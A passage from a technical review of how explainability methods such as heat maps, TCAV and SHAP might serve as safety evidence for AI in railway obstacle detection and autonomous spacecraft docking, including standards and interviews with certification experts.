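The architecture combines dissimilar paths, so that one flaw is unlikely to affect them all. Cameras feed a network that finds the track and others that find people and large objects. Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, feeds both an AI detector and a conventional one. A fusion component merges the results, and another component compares them with the map and the train's position to decide whether an object is an obstacle. Meller and colleagues mention using one path for performance and another for explainability. An assessor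 could then follow the explainable path in detail and treat the stronger network as an addition. This would work only if the explainable path could meet much of the safety target by itself.

The project also developed a monitor that compares objects with stored examples of everything the system should expect. In the examples in *safe.trAIn* (Zeller, 2025), it correctly flagged a shopping cart and a signal box as unknown. For a train, such a monitor is almost an obstacle detector, since any unknown object on the rails is a reason to brake. But the train shouldn't brake for a signal box beside the rails, so the monitor still depends on the track detector to establish whether an object is on them.

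### How safe.trAIn used explanations

Zeller describes five pillars of the safety case: the development process, redundancy, an understanding of why the system behaves as it does, testing, and monitoring in operation. The third pillar concerns whether the system "does the right things for the right reasons". Zeller considers a full explanation from camera to brakes infeasible, so engineers explain each component as far as they can. A railway expert then reviews the behaviour with the help of a perception expert.

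The project began with very few measures of explainability. In *safe.trAIn*, Weiß, Drabek and colleagues shortlisted four methods that might fill this gap.

| Method | What it offers | Main drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive layer-wise relevance propagation (CLRP) | A separate heat map for each class | Explains one image at a time; does not suit every network |
| Soft decision tree | Rules that describe the network, or a readable replacement for it | Scales badly to complex networks; the replacement performs much worse |
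| Grad-CAM | Detail about a single prediction, with little effort | Explains one image at a time; resembles a measure already in use |
| SHAP | The contribution of each image region or concept | Very slow; relies on an approximate model that is itself hard to explain |

They then asked the project partners in an anonymous survey which method would add most to the safety argument. A survey is a weak basis for choosing, because it records what engineers expect to be useful and does not test how faithfully the methods explain the project's own networks. None of the four methods appears by name among the 20 measures the project adopted. Weiß and colleagues also report that there is no established procedure for deciding when a set of measures is sufficient.

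For the track detector, the team computed a saliency map, kept only the pixels above a threshold and measured their overlap with the true track as an IoU score. The score measures plausibility, not fidelity, and depends on the threshold. Suppose the track covers 10,000 pixels. With the same network and saliency map, a strict threshold might keep 3,000 pixels, all on the track, for a score of 0.30, while a looser one might keep 12,000, of which 9,000 are on the track, for a score of 0.69. Zeller presents the method as a baseline and a way to start a discussion.

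**Concepts.** The team also used TCAV, one of the concept-based methods that look for a direction in a network's internal activations. Engineers find the direction that separates images of a concept, such as "person on rails", from other images. For a class k and a concept C,

$$\mathrm{TCAV} = \frac{\text{images of class } k \text{ whose score rises in the direction of } C}{\text{all images of class } k}$$

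If a small step in that direction raises the "obstacle" score for 80 of 100 obstacle images, the concept score is 0.8. The concept score measures how often the output rises but not by how much. An engineer worried about orange vests could define "orange vest" as a concept and check its concept score for people.

In the project's test, the concepts "vehicle on rail" and "human on rail" had identical scores for the class "obstacle". Zeller concludes that the network was responding to a context they share. That context might be the rails, in which case the network could overlook someone beside them. But the equal scores could also be a coincidence, so engineers would need to test images of people on and beside the rails. When a concept was missing, the team tried retraining the network with images that contained it. Zeller also notes that there are no clear guidelines for interpreting the scores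 or setting thresholds.

**Weak subsets.** Another method looks for groups of people the detector handles badly. A general image-and-text model labels each pedestrian with attributes such as age or clothing. An algorithm then searches combinations of up to four attributes for groups on which performance drops. Weiß and colleagues used it to find the five weakest groups for the project's person detector on RailSem19, a public set of rail images. The labels were fairly reliable for age and gender but poor for accessories and posture, so the method might miss a weak group such as people lying down. It doesn't show why the detector fails, but engineers can check each result with new images.

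Another measure, visual inspection coverage, records how long an expert spends examining the network's results with an analysis tool. It could show that a review took place, but not that the reviewer understood the network.

These methods fit into an argument built around 22 known weaknesses of AI. For each weakness, engineers set goals specific to the train, turn them into verifiable requirements, and choose measures to meet them. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) applies this procedure to the track detector for three weaknesses it treats as especially critical: inaccurate labels, synthetic data and a lack of robustness. The full list also includes a lack of explainability, which Zeller and Schnitzer count among the weaknesses that existing methods can sufficiently mitigate, citing a review of explanation methods. The existence of many methods is poor support for that conclusion,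 because the project still had to show that one of them worked on its detector.

### What the assessors concluded

Röhrig's assessment was less favourable. The argument did not convince Röhrig of the value of heat maps, because interpreting them is highly subjective. The choice of acceptance thresholds and the statistical strength of the tests were also unconvincing. Röhrig adds that the individual AI components had weaknesses in explainability, and that it was unclear whether combining them improved performance.

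The reports also differ on redundancy. Meller and colleagues describe dissimilar paths as part of the architecture, whereas Röhrig writes that the project considered the idea but did not implement it. Both may be right if the design included the paths and the prototype did not fully implement them, but an assessor can give credit only for what engineers have built and tested.

The detector was not good enough for its intended use, and TÜV NORD confirms that it fell short of the 600-metre range. Both assessors still consider the general approach promising if developers carry it out more thoroughly. They also criticise the project for not examining whether its software tools were fit for safety work. Tools that train a network can introduce faults directly into the product, and a faulty explanation tool could hide an existing fault.

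The project added a "section 2½" to the technical safety report that EN 50129 requires. In it, developers can disclose faults that tests reveal but engineers cannot remove, and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. A programmer can correct a faulty line in ordinary software, but retraining a network to find people who are lying down may make it worse at finding people who are standing. An explanation could help to establish how far such a fault extends.

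The TÜV companies were members of the consortium, and TÜV Rheinland led the work on requirements, so this trial assessment was not fully independent. If anything, their involvement makes their criticism more credible. Both companies also expect assessments of AI to depend more on individual expert judgement and less on checking conformity to rules. Subjective heat maps would be a particular problem then, because two competent assessors could disagree about the same maps.

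### Tables and time series

*Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, by engineers at the train maker Alstom, discusses railway data other than camera images. Railways use AI to predict faults in track circuits, which detect trains electrically, and in point machines, the motors that move the rails at a junction. The data consists of tables and time series, such as the current a motor draws as it moves the rails. The paper notes that research on explanations concentrates on images, even though tables and time series are highly important to railways.

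It selects methods based first on the type of data and the question. For post-hoc explanations, it suggests SHAP for tables and saliency maps for images. Engineers use global explanations during training and local ones in operation. In one example, a model predicts from nine features whether a passenger will take an express train, and a SHAP analysis shows that longer trips make the model more likely to predict an express.

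The paper warns that some of those nine features are probably correlated, in which case SHAP may misrepresent how the model decides. It argues that if explanations become a safety or regulatory requirement, someone must track and verify the mathematical assumptions behind them. An explanation method would then need its own conditions of use.

For example, suppose a model receives six seconds of motor current from a point machine, with 100 readings per second. Neighbouring readings are almost identical, so a separate SHAP score for each of the 600 would mean little. Engineers could instead group the readings into unlocking, moving and locking phases. Three phases have only eight subsets, so engineers could calculate the scores without sampling subsets, and maintenance staff could relate each phase to a part of the machine.

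The phases may still be correlated, because a stiff mechanism can raise the current in all of them. If SHAP replaces the moving phase with one from a healthy machine, it may create a curve that no real machine produces. The developer could measure the correlation before approval and set a limit on it. If the correlation rose from 0.2 to 0.8 after a change of lubricant, the explanations would no longer be sound evidence, even if the model's predictions were as accurate as before. A safety case would therefore need to require monitoring of the correlation as well as the model's accuracy.

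Alstom's engineers also recommend networks that limit how fast the output can change. For a model f with a limit K,

$$\lVert f(x_1) - f(x_2) \rVert \le K \lVert x_1 - x_2 \rVert$$

Suppose the model's score can change by at most K times the size of a change to its input. If K is 2, the score is 0.8 and the alarm threshold is 0.5, no input change smaller than 0.15 can cancel the alarm. Such a limit would also help with explanations, because Bilodeau and colleagues' method of testing whether a model reacts to a feature requires one. However, the guarantee covers only small changes, and fog alters nearly every pixel of an image.

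### What counts as an adequate explanation

The three cases differ in how they would handle a network that might be recognising orange vests rather than people. Under SAFEXPLAIN's plan, the developer could use explanations to help persuade the authority that the network had learned to recognise people, but the plan sets no standard for rejecting an explanation. In safe.trAIn, a railway expert and a perception expert would have to agree that the network was not relying on the vest, and the assessor would then have to trust their judgement.

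Alstom's engineers demand more, arguing that the only safe way for now to get a trustworthy explanation is to use a model that is interpretable by design, such as a linear regression or a decision tree. An assessor could then check that no rule depended on the vest. Their example of such a model is a 1991 rule-based system for interlocking, the function that prevents conflicting train movements. They consider causal methods promising but immature. Requiring an interpretable model is realistic for a few measurements from a point machine, but for a camera that has to find a person 600 metres away, it would exclude every detector in safe.trAIn that relies on a deep network.

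*Interpretable Railway Object Classification using Part-Prototype Networks* (2026) describes a network that classifies pedestrians and obstacles in rail images by comparing parts of each image with prototypes, which are typical patches learned from the training images. An engineer can inspect the prototypes and see whether one of them is an orange vest. On OSDaR23, a set of railway sensor data, carefully chosen variations of the training images improved precision and recall and produced visually robust prototypes. But the network measures similarity using its own internal features, so a patch that looks like a shoulder to the engineer may match other images mainly by colour. Engineers would therefore still have to test the network on photographs of the same people without their vests.

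## Autonomous spacecraft

A train can brake and wait for help if its obstacle detector seems unreliable, but a spacecraft approaching a satellite keeps drifting towards it even with its engines off, so waiting may be dangerous. Operators may also be unable to respond in time. A ground station can communicate with a craft in low orbit for only about ten minutes at a time, and a radio signal takes between 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars. The on-board software therefore has to accept or reject a neural network's output without an operator's help.

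Companies and space agencies want to inspect, refuel and repair satellites in orbit, according to *NeRF-based Visualization of 3D Cues Supporting Data-Driven Spacecraft Pose Estimation* (2025). If a satellite has no markers or radio link to guide an approaching spacecraft, the spacecraft has to use its own sensors to work out the satellite's position and orientation (its pose). Engineers usually train a neural network to estimate the pose from camera images.

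### How space changes the problem

Autonomous spacecraft usually carry no people, but a collision can still harm others by scattering debris into orbits they use. A study for the European Space Agency (ESA) concludes that mission safety in uncrewed rendezvous mainly means not creating debris.

The right response to a bad estimate depends on when it occurs. Stesina, Niero and Corpino (2026) point out that every docking has a "point of no return", after which the craft can no longer back away and must complete the manoeuvre. From then on, rejecting the network's estimate helps only if another sensor can take over.

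Engineers rarely have photographs of the target satellite in orbit, so they train the network on images rendered from a computer model of it. Like the training, heat maps computed on these images can miss effects that appear only in real photographs. For example, a heat map might show that the network relies on a sharp panel edge, which direct sunlight could wash out in a real photograph.

Radiation can also change the network after launch by flipping a bit in memory. If a 32-bit floating-point weight is 0.5, flipping its last bit changes it by less than a ten-millionth, but flipping the top bit of its exponent changes it to about 10³⁸. An explanation computed before launch is based on the original weights, so it may no longer apply to the running network.

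### Explainability in the ECSS documents

European space projects mostly follow standards from the European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS), which customers make binding by writing them into contracts. The software product assurance standard, ECSS-Q-ST-80, covers software for spacecraft, launchers and ground equipment. ECSS's *Machine learning handbook* (2024) quotes the ten characteristics that the standard used at the time to specify software quality, which included reliability, security and "suitability for safety" but not explainability.

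ECSS replaced that edition of the standard on 30 April 2025. Five months later, MDA Space and Critical Systems Labs (2025) still wrote that the ECSS software standards did not account for AI. An ECSS (2025) chart of standards lists one on machine learning software, ECSS-E-ST-40-02C, which could turn some of the handbook's advice into requirements.

The handbook's advice is currently optional. It recommends starting with a readable model, such as a decision tree, and using a more complex one only if the performance gain justifies it. It also says that some applications gain nothing from explainability and can prioritise performance. For testing, it suggests using Grad-CAM or other saliency maps to find inputs that cause unexpected behaviour. Transfer learning can cause such behaviour because a network adapted from another task may retain responses that are unsuitable in orbit.

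The handbook warns that every explanation method gives only a partial understanding, so engineers should draw conclusions with care. Its section on explainability sets no test that an explanation must pass.

The handbook's rules on criticality matter more in practice. ECSS grades software from category A to category D by the worst consequence of a failure and whether anything else can compensate for it. The handbook covers only B, C and D. Software in a function whose failure would be catastrophic belongs to category A, or to B if hardware, an operational procedure or other software can compensate. Any compensating software must itself meet category A.

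The handbook treats a collision during rendezvous as catastrophic. A pose network that steered the craft without an independent check would therefore be category A software, which the handbook excludes. Even a perfectly faithful explanation would not change this, because explanations are not among the compensating provisions. Explanations could contribute indirectly, for example if an operational procedure required engineers to study heat maps before letting the craft approach.

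The handbook's preferred check is a "safety cage", which works like the safety bags in other industries. In its rendezvous example, a network estimates the distance to the target, and a Kalman filter calculates the range where that distance should lie. A Kalman filter is a conventional algorithm that combines a prediction from known motion with new measurements. Suppose the last distance was 20 metres, the craft is closing at 5 centimetres per second, and the filter allows an error of 30 centimetres. One second later, the network's estimate should lie between 19.65 and 20.25 metres. If the estimate is 17 metres, the software raises an alarm, and the craft relies on its other sensors or moves away.

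Checking the network against the filter catches sudden errors better than slow ones. If the filter takes its measurements from the network, an error that grows by a centimetre per second could shift the filter's range along with it. The filter therefore needs at least one other source of data.

The handbook also advises, "Do not mitigate ML with more ML", partly because two learned models may fail for the same reason. SAFEXPLAIN's anomaly detectors are neural networks, so using them as the main safeguard would go against this advice. The handbook is not entirely consistent, because it also suggests using groups of models to protect against radiation faults. A reasonable compromise is to let learned detectors add warnings while conventional software enforces the limits.

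Other projects are trying to fill the gaps in the standards. Thales Alenia Space (2025) proposes combining AMLAS with ECSS processes, which would give space projects a structured safety argument with explicit levels of confidence. ESA's *PASSIONS Executive Summary Report* calls for evidence about the data, the trained model, the implemented model and its operation. Separating the trained model from the implemented one is useful because engineers often remove connections or round the weights to fit a network onto a small computer. Heat maps from the original network may not describe the version that flies, so engineers should recompute them. ESA has also run a project on verifying machine learning, intended as a step towards extending the handbook. Its test cases included telemetry monitoring and vision-based navigation.

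### AIKO's docking case in SAFEXPLAIN

AIKO's case in the SAFEXPLAIN project was a spacecraft that approaches a satellite and docks with it autonomously. A network identifies the target and estimates its pose from greyscale images. AI-on-Demand Platform's *Towards safely automating space mission operations* (2023) lists the difficulties as low image resolution, sensor noise, changing lighting, and backgrounds that may be black space, the Earth or another object in orbit.

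The main hazards resemble SMIRK's. If the network places the target too far away, the craft may brake too late and hit it. If the supervision rejects good estimates, the craft may abandon a safe approach and waste fuel it cannot replace. Developers could start testing for both hazards with the aerospace scenarios in exida Development's catalogue.

AIKO used the "Safety Pattern 2" architecture, which combines redundancy, diagnostics and supervision. insideHPC reports that the platform checked for drift and sensor faults in the space version of the project's Core Demo, where the network only influenced the docking decision.

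In a live demonstration in 2025, AIKO simulated a docking approach and introduced sensor noise, delayed images and disturbances to the model. Delays matter because the target keeps moving. If a satellite tumbles at 3 degrees per second, an image that arrives two seconds late gives an orientation that is 6 degrees out of date. The diagnostics detected every introduced fault, while a safety control module continuously assessed whether docking was still feasible.

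That is a good result for a demonstration but weak evidence for qualification, because AIKO does not report how many faults it introduced or how often the diagnostics raised a false alarm. If there were ten independent faults and the diagnostics caught them all, the true detection rate could still be as low as 74% (at 95% confidence). The test also covered only faults that the team had thought of in advance.

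AIKO says the system acts safely under unexpected conditions but does not specify which manoeuvre follows a rejected estimate. A safety case would have to specify one for each part of the approach. Far from the target, the craft might hold its distance or retreat. Once it could no longer abort the approach, it would need a second source of pose data accurate enough to finish the docking.

The demonstration that AIKO calls "explainable AI in action" mainly showed fault detection, which does not reveal which parts of the satellite the network uses. AIKO also says the project provides explainability tools for each of its applications. Those tools could help engineers investigate this before launch, but AIKO reports no results from them for the pose network.

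The software ran on an NVIDIA Orin AGX computer. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1* records that the partners had moved their case studies to the Orin platform by March 2024 and were working on guarantees that the software would respond in time. AIKO does not report running times or pose errors.

*Vision Foundation Models with Synthetic-Only Training for Monocular Spacecraft Pose Estimation* (Church and Nikolian, 2026) gives such figures for a different network on a related computer, the Orin NX. Church and Nikolian trained the network only on synthetic images and tested it on two sets of laboratory photographs of a model satellite.

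| Measure | Church and Nikolian | Previous best |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rotation error, sunlamp images | 1.56° | 2.66° |
| Mean rotation error, lightbox images | 1.17° | 1.75° |
| Time for one run of the network | 133.8 ms | – |
| Power used by the board | 32 W | – |

If a docking port is two metres from the satellite's centre, a rotation error of 1.56° shifts its estimated position by about 5 centimetres. That error is an average, and errors on individual images can be much larger. The accuracy figures come from three networks that each process four rotated versions of an image. Doing those 12 runs one after another would take about 1.6 seconds on the Orin NX.

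Many explanation methods would take far longer. A saliency map made from 2,000 masked images, as in Florez-Zela's pedestrian tests, would take about four and a half minutes with this network. At 5 centimetres per second, the craft would travel 13 metres in that time.

### Finding what a pose network relies on

Engineers have more time before launch than during flight. *NeRF-based Visualization of 3D Cues* presents a method for showing which parts of a satellite a network uses to estimate the satellite's pose. The method uses a neural radiance field (NeRF), a network that represents a three-dimensional scene and can draw it from any viewpoint. Given a pose, the NeRF draws the satellite in that pose.

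In principle, an image generator can learn from the responses of a network that estimates a satellite's pose. The generator draws the satellite in a known pose, the pose network estimates the pose from the drawing, and training adjusts the generator until the estimate matches the known pose. Training does little to make the generator draw parts of the satellite that do not help the pose network. If the drawings showed only one antenna, engineers would suspect that the network depended on that antenna and might fail when the antenna was in shadow.

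Unlike an ordinary heat map, one three-dimensional picture can cover many viewpoints, which brings it closer to the general claims that a safety case needs. But the drawings may look unlike any photograph, so the network may respond to them in ways that it would not in orbit. Several different drawings might also lead to the same pose estimates. Engineers could check the suspicion about the antenna by comparing pose errors on renderings of the satellite with and without it.

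The experiments examined features used by state-of-the-art pose networks. The paper's stated contributions are the visualisation method and the resulting insights, and neither is a test against a safety requirement. To use the method in a safety case, a developer would need to start with a requirement, such as a maximum pose error when any one part of the target is in shadow. The pictures could then help the developer choose which parts to test first.

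*Explainable AI-Enhanced Supervisory Control for High-Precision Spacecraft Formation* (2025) describes a control system for spacecraft that must hold precise positions relative to each other. A supervisor made of explicit rules moves the spacecraft from one phase of the mission to the next, and machine learning only selects parameters, such as how long a phase should last. As a safety condition, the supervisor starts the next phase only if the current controller can reach a state that the next phase permits.

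The evidence from simulated missions includes limits that position errors stayed below in 99% of cases. Errors can exceed these limits in the remaining 1%, so the argument also depends on the rules, which an assessor can read without a post-hoc explanation. Readable rules are harder to achieve in pose estimation, where the network has to interpret the image itself.

### The ENFIELD guidelines

In October 2026, the EU-funded AI project ENFIELD published *Guidelines for Space, Earth Observation, and AAM AI-based Solution Development*, written by Neophytides (2026) with Ignacio Vidal Franco of Boeing Spain. AAM stands for advanced air mobility, which includes air taxis. The guidelines conclude that good technical performance is not enough for operational use. A system also needs explainability, traceability, uncertainty estimates, consistency with physics, representative data, tests under changed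 conditions, human oversight and a deterministic fallback.

The guidelines cover functions on board and on the ground, including perception, guidance and satellite image processing. Their summary treats explainability as a general condition for adoption and does not match particular explanation methods to these functions, so it does not help a developer choose between, for example, SHAP and a saliency map for a pose network. It also sensibly recommends early contact with regulators, gradual deployment, simulation, runtime monitoring and thorough documentation.

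The references include two reviews of explainable AI, but both are about Earth observation, and their evidence does not transfer easily to docking. An analyst who distrusts a crop map can compare it with another image the next day, whereas a spacecraft close to its target may have only seconds to act. Neophytides also draws on aviation guidance from European and American regulators, which is more relevant to air taxis than to an uncrewed satellite that needs no certificate.

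### Signals on board and explanations on the ground

A spacecraft that must act alone needs a signal that conventional software can compare with a limit. Some pose estimator designs can make this signal easier to obtain. *A Survey on Deep Learning-Based Monocular Spacecraft Pose Estimation* (2023) notes that networks that go directly from image to pose are especially hard to explain. Khan (2026), in *Addressing Domain Gap in Vision-Based RPO Technologies for Inspection and Life Extension*, describes a system that first finds the target and then locates known points on it, such as the corners of a panel. The system also produces quality measures for the onboard fault-handling software.

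One possible measure checks whether the points fit the estimated pose. If Xᵢ is the position of point i on a model of the satellite, R and t are the estimated rotation and position, π is the projection onto the camera image, and uᵢ is the pixel where the network placed the point, the error is

$$r_i = \lVert u_i - \pi(R X_i + t) \rVert$$

If seven points have errors below 2 pixels and an eighth has an error of 30, the software can discard the eighth and recalculate the pose. An engineer can also see which part of the satellite caused the problem. But the check can miss errors on symmetrical satellites. If the network mislabels every corner of a plain cube as if the cube had turned by 90 degrees, all the points still fit perfectly.

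Another option is conformal prediction, which turns past errors into a limit on future ones. Engineers measure the network's error on n calibration images that they did not use for training, sort the errors from smallest to largest, and take as the limit q the one at position

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

where α is the acceptable share of failures. With 99 images and α = 5%, the limit is the 95th smallest error. If that is 12 centimetres, the error on a new image will be at most 12 centimetres with a probability of at least 95%. The guarantee assumes that the new image comes from the same conditions as the calibration images, so calibration on rendered images may give false confidence in orbit. *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift* (2026) addresses this problem. The guarantee is also an average, and the 5% of failures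 might all occur when the Sun is behind the target.

The 2023 survey lists conformal methods as a way to improve explainability, but the error limits they produce do not explain why the network produced a given pose estimate.

Detecting deliberate tampering also calls for a fast signal. ESA's *Explainable Secure Deep Learning Software for Spacecraft GNC Systems* (2025) studies attacks on a pose network and on a learned system for planetary landing, and ways to detect them. An explanation method could provide input to such a detector if it ran fast enough, but its output would need a tested threshold, like any other alarm.

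Ground operators can study a problem in a spacecraft's telemetry for hours and compare several kinds of evidence. Telemetry is the stream of temperatures, voltages and other measurements that the craft sends to Earth. If a model flagged an unusual pattern, SHAP scores might attribute the alert mainly to the current in one motor, and an engineer could inspect the raw readings. A misleading score would delay the engineer, but the engineer could still discover the mistake. MDA Space and Critical Systems Labs propose that AI-based telemetry monitoring should reduce the safety risk compared with the same system without it. An assessor could test this by counting the faults that operators catch and miss with and without the model, including any they miss because they rely on it.

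Engineers can compute detailed explanations on the ground if the spacecraft saves the right data. The ECSS handbook recommends recording the inputs and outputs of both the network and the safety cage whenever the cage rejects a result, and keeping the original and flight versions of the network. Engineers can then rerun the network on the recorded image and produce as many heat maps as they need. They would also need a checksum of the weights from the moment of the failure to tell whether radiation had altered the network.

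Storage and radio links limit how many images the craft can save and send. An uncompressed greyscale image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels contains about 8.4 million bits. Sending it at 100,000 bits per second would take 84 seconds, so the craft could send only seven in a ten-minute pass. The developer therefore has to decide before launch which images an investigation would need, such as the last one the safety cage accepted and the first few it rejected.

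## What certification experts accept as evidence

Developers in all three domains hope to use explanations to persuade assessors, but most published accounts of this idea come from developers and researchers rather than assessors. For *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI*, Fresz, Göbels and colleagues (2024) asked 15 experts in certification and explainable AI about it. They report that explanation methods help developers find biases and failures in their models but will probably have a limited effect on certification, because certification relies on complete and correct information about a system.

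### The 15 interviews

Fresz and colleagues recruited the experts from their own professional networks. Candidates had to know about both fields and have a current project or a publication in at least one. All of them came from or lived permanently in Germany, Austria or Switzerland. The team excluded two other interviewees for lack of expertise.

The team held the interviews by video call between January and March 2024. They asked about each person's job, use of explanation methods, views on the methods' role in certification, and hopes for the future. Two coders then sorted the answers into themes drawn from the transcripts rather than from a list fixed in advance. They began with three transcripts, compared their coding in a workshop, and settled ambiguous passages in a final workshop.

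The experts gave examples that support the first finding. One used explanations to discover errors in an image model, another to discover bias in a text model. A third found new groupings in a data set, and specialists in the subject considered them sensible. Other projects failed because users found the explanations too complex. The methods one expert tried on time series could not detect patterns in the frequency of a signal, which would be a serious gap for railway equipment that engineers monitor through motor currents. Many of the experts' organisations use SHAP because it is free and easy to run, although the experts doubt its reliability.

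### Why they expect a limited role

Two of the experts pointed out that certifiers check whether a manufacturer's evidence meets the requirements of a standard, but generally assume that the evidence itself is correct. Explanations may be incorrect even if everyone is honest. A dishonest developer could also manipulate them. Fresz and colleagues cite research in which developers made models produce almost any explanation they wanted. Either the manufacturer has to guarantee that its explanations are correct, which is hardly possible today, or the certifier has to examine how the manufacturer generated them. Few certifiers know enough about explanation methods to do that.

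Test reports can also be wrong, but an assessor who doubts one can ask for the test to be repeated with new images. A faulty detector may then miss people it should have found, which would reveal the fault. Repeating a flawed explanation method, however, may just produce the same misleading heat map.

Another expert described two assumptions behind ordinary software testing that neural networks break. Engineers assume that a competent programmer does not make completely unpredictable errors, but nobody programmed the network's decisions. They also assume that one test stands for a whole class of similar inputs, so if a speed limiter works at 61 km/h, they expect it to work at 62. With a neural network, engineers can't easily tell which images it treats as similar, so an explanation that reliably grouped such images would be very useful to a tester. The expert's own, more modest advice was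 that developers should write down the assumptions behind their models and explanation methods.

Nearly all the experts agreed that explainability is not truly measurable, or that measuring it would at least require user studies. This objection is weaker than it seems, because the interviewers introduced the topic by describing the EU AI Act's demand for "sufficient" explainability, so the experts were partly answering a question about how well users can understand a whole system. A safety case has to establish whether a particular explanation supports a particular claim, which doesn't require measuring users' understanding but is difficult for other reasons, including the lack of a pass threshold for fidelity.

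### Where the experts disagreed

One group of experts expected explanations to have little influence on certification, either because regulators can set performance thresholds instead or because explanation methods can never be robust and complete enough for complex systems. The other group, which included many who had used the methods successfully, argued that certification exists to prevent harmful defects and that explanations have uncovered such defects. Even this group saw explanations as a small piece of evidence alongside testing and formal verification, with human inspectors still making the judgement.

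Fresz and colleagues also list the impact each expert expected. The table separates the five experts who actively research explainable AI from the other ten.

| Expected impact on certification | Active researchers | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 | 3 |
| Low to medium | 0 | 3 |
| Medium | 4 | 4 |
| Medium to high | 1 | 0 |

None of the 15 experts expected a high impact, but nine expected at least a medium one, so "limited" should not be read as negligible. Those nine included all five researchers, who may be more hopeful because they understand the methods better or have a stake in them. With so few people, the pattern could also be chance. The interview guide contains no rating scale, so the team presumably graded the expected impact based on what each expert said.

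People often decide by intuition and construct reasons afterwards, and one expert with a background in neuroscience thought that explanation methods do much the same for a network. In this expert's view, the only true explanation would be the full calculation from input to output, which is too long for anyone to follow. Fresz and colleagues reply that an ideal method would summarise the calculation correctly, for instance in terms of concepts. That may be possible in principle, but the assessor would still need a way to check the summary.

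Another expert proposed that authorities could approve AI if they expected it to reduce traffic injuries and deaths, instead of setting a fixed safety threshold for each system. Explanations would then matter less at approval, but they could still help authorities judge whether a reduction measured in one city would hold in another.

### What the sample leaves open

Fresz and colleagues believe that interviewing more people with similar knowledge would not have changed the findings, because opinions had converged. That is hard to accept, since the team drew its sample from its own contacts in three neighbouring countries. Assessors in Japan or the United States, or assessors who had never worked with explanation methods, might well answer differently. To protect the experts' anonymity, the team does not state how many of them assess products for a living, or in which industries.

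The experts gave general opinions. Nobody showed them the same safety case with and without heat maps and asked whether they would approve the system. They also spoke before ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, which lists explainability as a safety-related property.

For *AIReg-Bench* (2025), a test of how well language models assess compliance with the EU AI Act, researchers interviewed six compliance experts about the materials that assessors consult. Some said the main item can be a single technical document, though assessors may ask for more as the discussion proceeds. Developers who want an explanation to count as evidence would therefore benefit from including it in that document, along with the explanation method's assumptions and known failures.

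Other researchers have studied engineers, who prepare evidence but do not judge it. *Explainability as a Compliance Requirement* (2025) draws on interviews with ten requirements engineers in regulated industries, including aerospace and automated vehicles. The engineers discussed AI tools that help write design documents, not AI that drives. In *Evaluating RE Practices for Explainability* (2026), practitioners thought aloud as they worked on explainability requirements for a Daimler Truck system that monitors the side of the vehicle. These studies could help a developer specify an explanation but cannot show whether an assessor would accept it.

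The assessment of safe.trAIn is more direct evidence than the reported approval of SAFEXPLAIN's lifecycle, because TÜV Rheinland's Röhrig judged an actual argument. Röhrig found the heat maps too subjective. The entities behind the SAFEXPLAIN approval are anonymous, so their opinion adds little.

The medical device industry, which has more approved AI products, offers a comparison. According to *A decade of review in global regulation and research of artificial intelligence*, regulators mainly infer an algorithm's reliability from performance tests and development documents without understanding its internal logic, which makes approval more uncertain. *Challenges and Recommendations in Regulating AI Medical Devices in the European Union* reports that too few notified bodies (the organisations authorised to assess products under EU law) can assess AI devices. If transport has a similar shortage,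 asking assessors to investigate explanation methods as well would lengthen the queue for assessment.

### The case for direct evidence

Some claims in a safety case are about why a model behaves as it does, for example that a detector responds to people and not to zebra crossings. Tests can support such claims, but they only check for shortcuts that somebody has thought of. *Explainable AI* (2026) argues that saliency maps and methods for discovering causes can reveal whether a system relies on physically meaningful features or on accidental correlations. It also argues that explanations could become a route to formal certification.

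The standards give this position some support. Fresz and colleagues note that ISO 21448 recommends analysing whether a model's decisions depend on relevant data, and that developers can make this analysis a pass/fail criterion in validation. The causal reading of ISO/PAS 8800 that Priyadershi and colleagues chose would support the position more strongly.

No finite set of tests can prove a model perfect. This largely answers the objection, which *Explainable AI* itself raises, that a perfect model would never fail and so would need no explanation. A stronger objection is that an explanation counts as direct evidence only if it is correct, and that a pass/fail criterion needs a threshold that nobody has justified. Even a correct explanation would not show how often a detector misses people, since a detector could respond only to people and still miss one in ten. Explanations might therefore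 support a claim about what the detector relies on, but the claim about its miss rate would still have to rest on tests.

### The case for supporting evidence

Most of the experts who favoured using explanations took this milder position, which is close to that of TR 5469. *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (2025) shows how it might work in British healthcare. Under the proposed framework, developers first use explanations to help fill in the hazard log, a running list of possible harms. The explanations later serve as supporting validation evidence in the clinical safety case, alongside the evidence that existing health standards require.

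An imperfect method can still help an assessor, even if its results are not conclusive. Suppose that 10 out of 100 pedestrian detectors rely on an undetected shortcut. Heat maps reveal the shortcut in seven of the 10, but also look suspicious for 18 of the 90 sound detectors. Of the 75 detectors with clean maps, three have the shortcut, so a clean result reduces the risk from 10% to 4%. Of the 25 with suspicious maps, seven have it, which raises the risk to 28% and justifies an extra round of tests.

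Nobody knows these rates for a real detector, so an assessor cannot judge how much support a clean heat map provides. Engineers could estimate the rates by training detectors with known shortcuts and counting how many the heat maps expose, although planted shortcuts may be easier to find than natural ones.

Developers can also choose which maps to submit. In the example, each method misses a shortcut 30% of the time. If a developer tries four such methods and their errors are independent, there is a 76% chance that at least one produces a clean map for a faulty detector. An assessor should therefore ask for every method the developer tried, including those that gave unfavorable results.

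Heat maps can point engineers to a fault during development. Once the engineers have confirmed and corrected it, the safety case can rest on the new tests alone. Explanations can therefore be useful even if, as a sceptic might argue, supporting evidence is unnecessary when the tests are sufficient and too weak to make up for tests that are not.

### The case for readable models

One expert in Fresz and colleagues' study saw little use for explanation methods in certification and wanted developers to use readable models that do not learn after deployment. Several others favoured simple, readable models wherever possible, and some considered AI inappropriate for any high-risk use. Alstom's engineers reached a similar conclusion for railways. Readable models are attractive because an assessor can examine the rules that will actually run, rather than an explanation that may not match them.

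The usual objection to readable models is that they are too weak for camera images. If a train operator chose one that detected fewer people, the assessor would understand the system better but the public would be less safe. Readable rules can also be wrong, so they need testing like any others.

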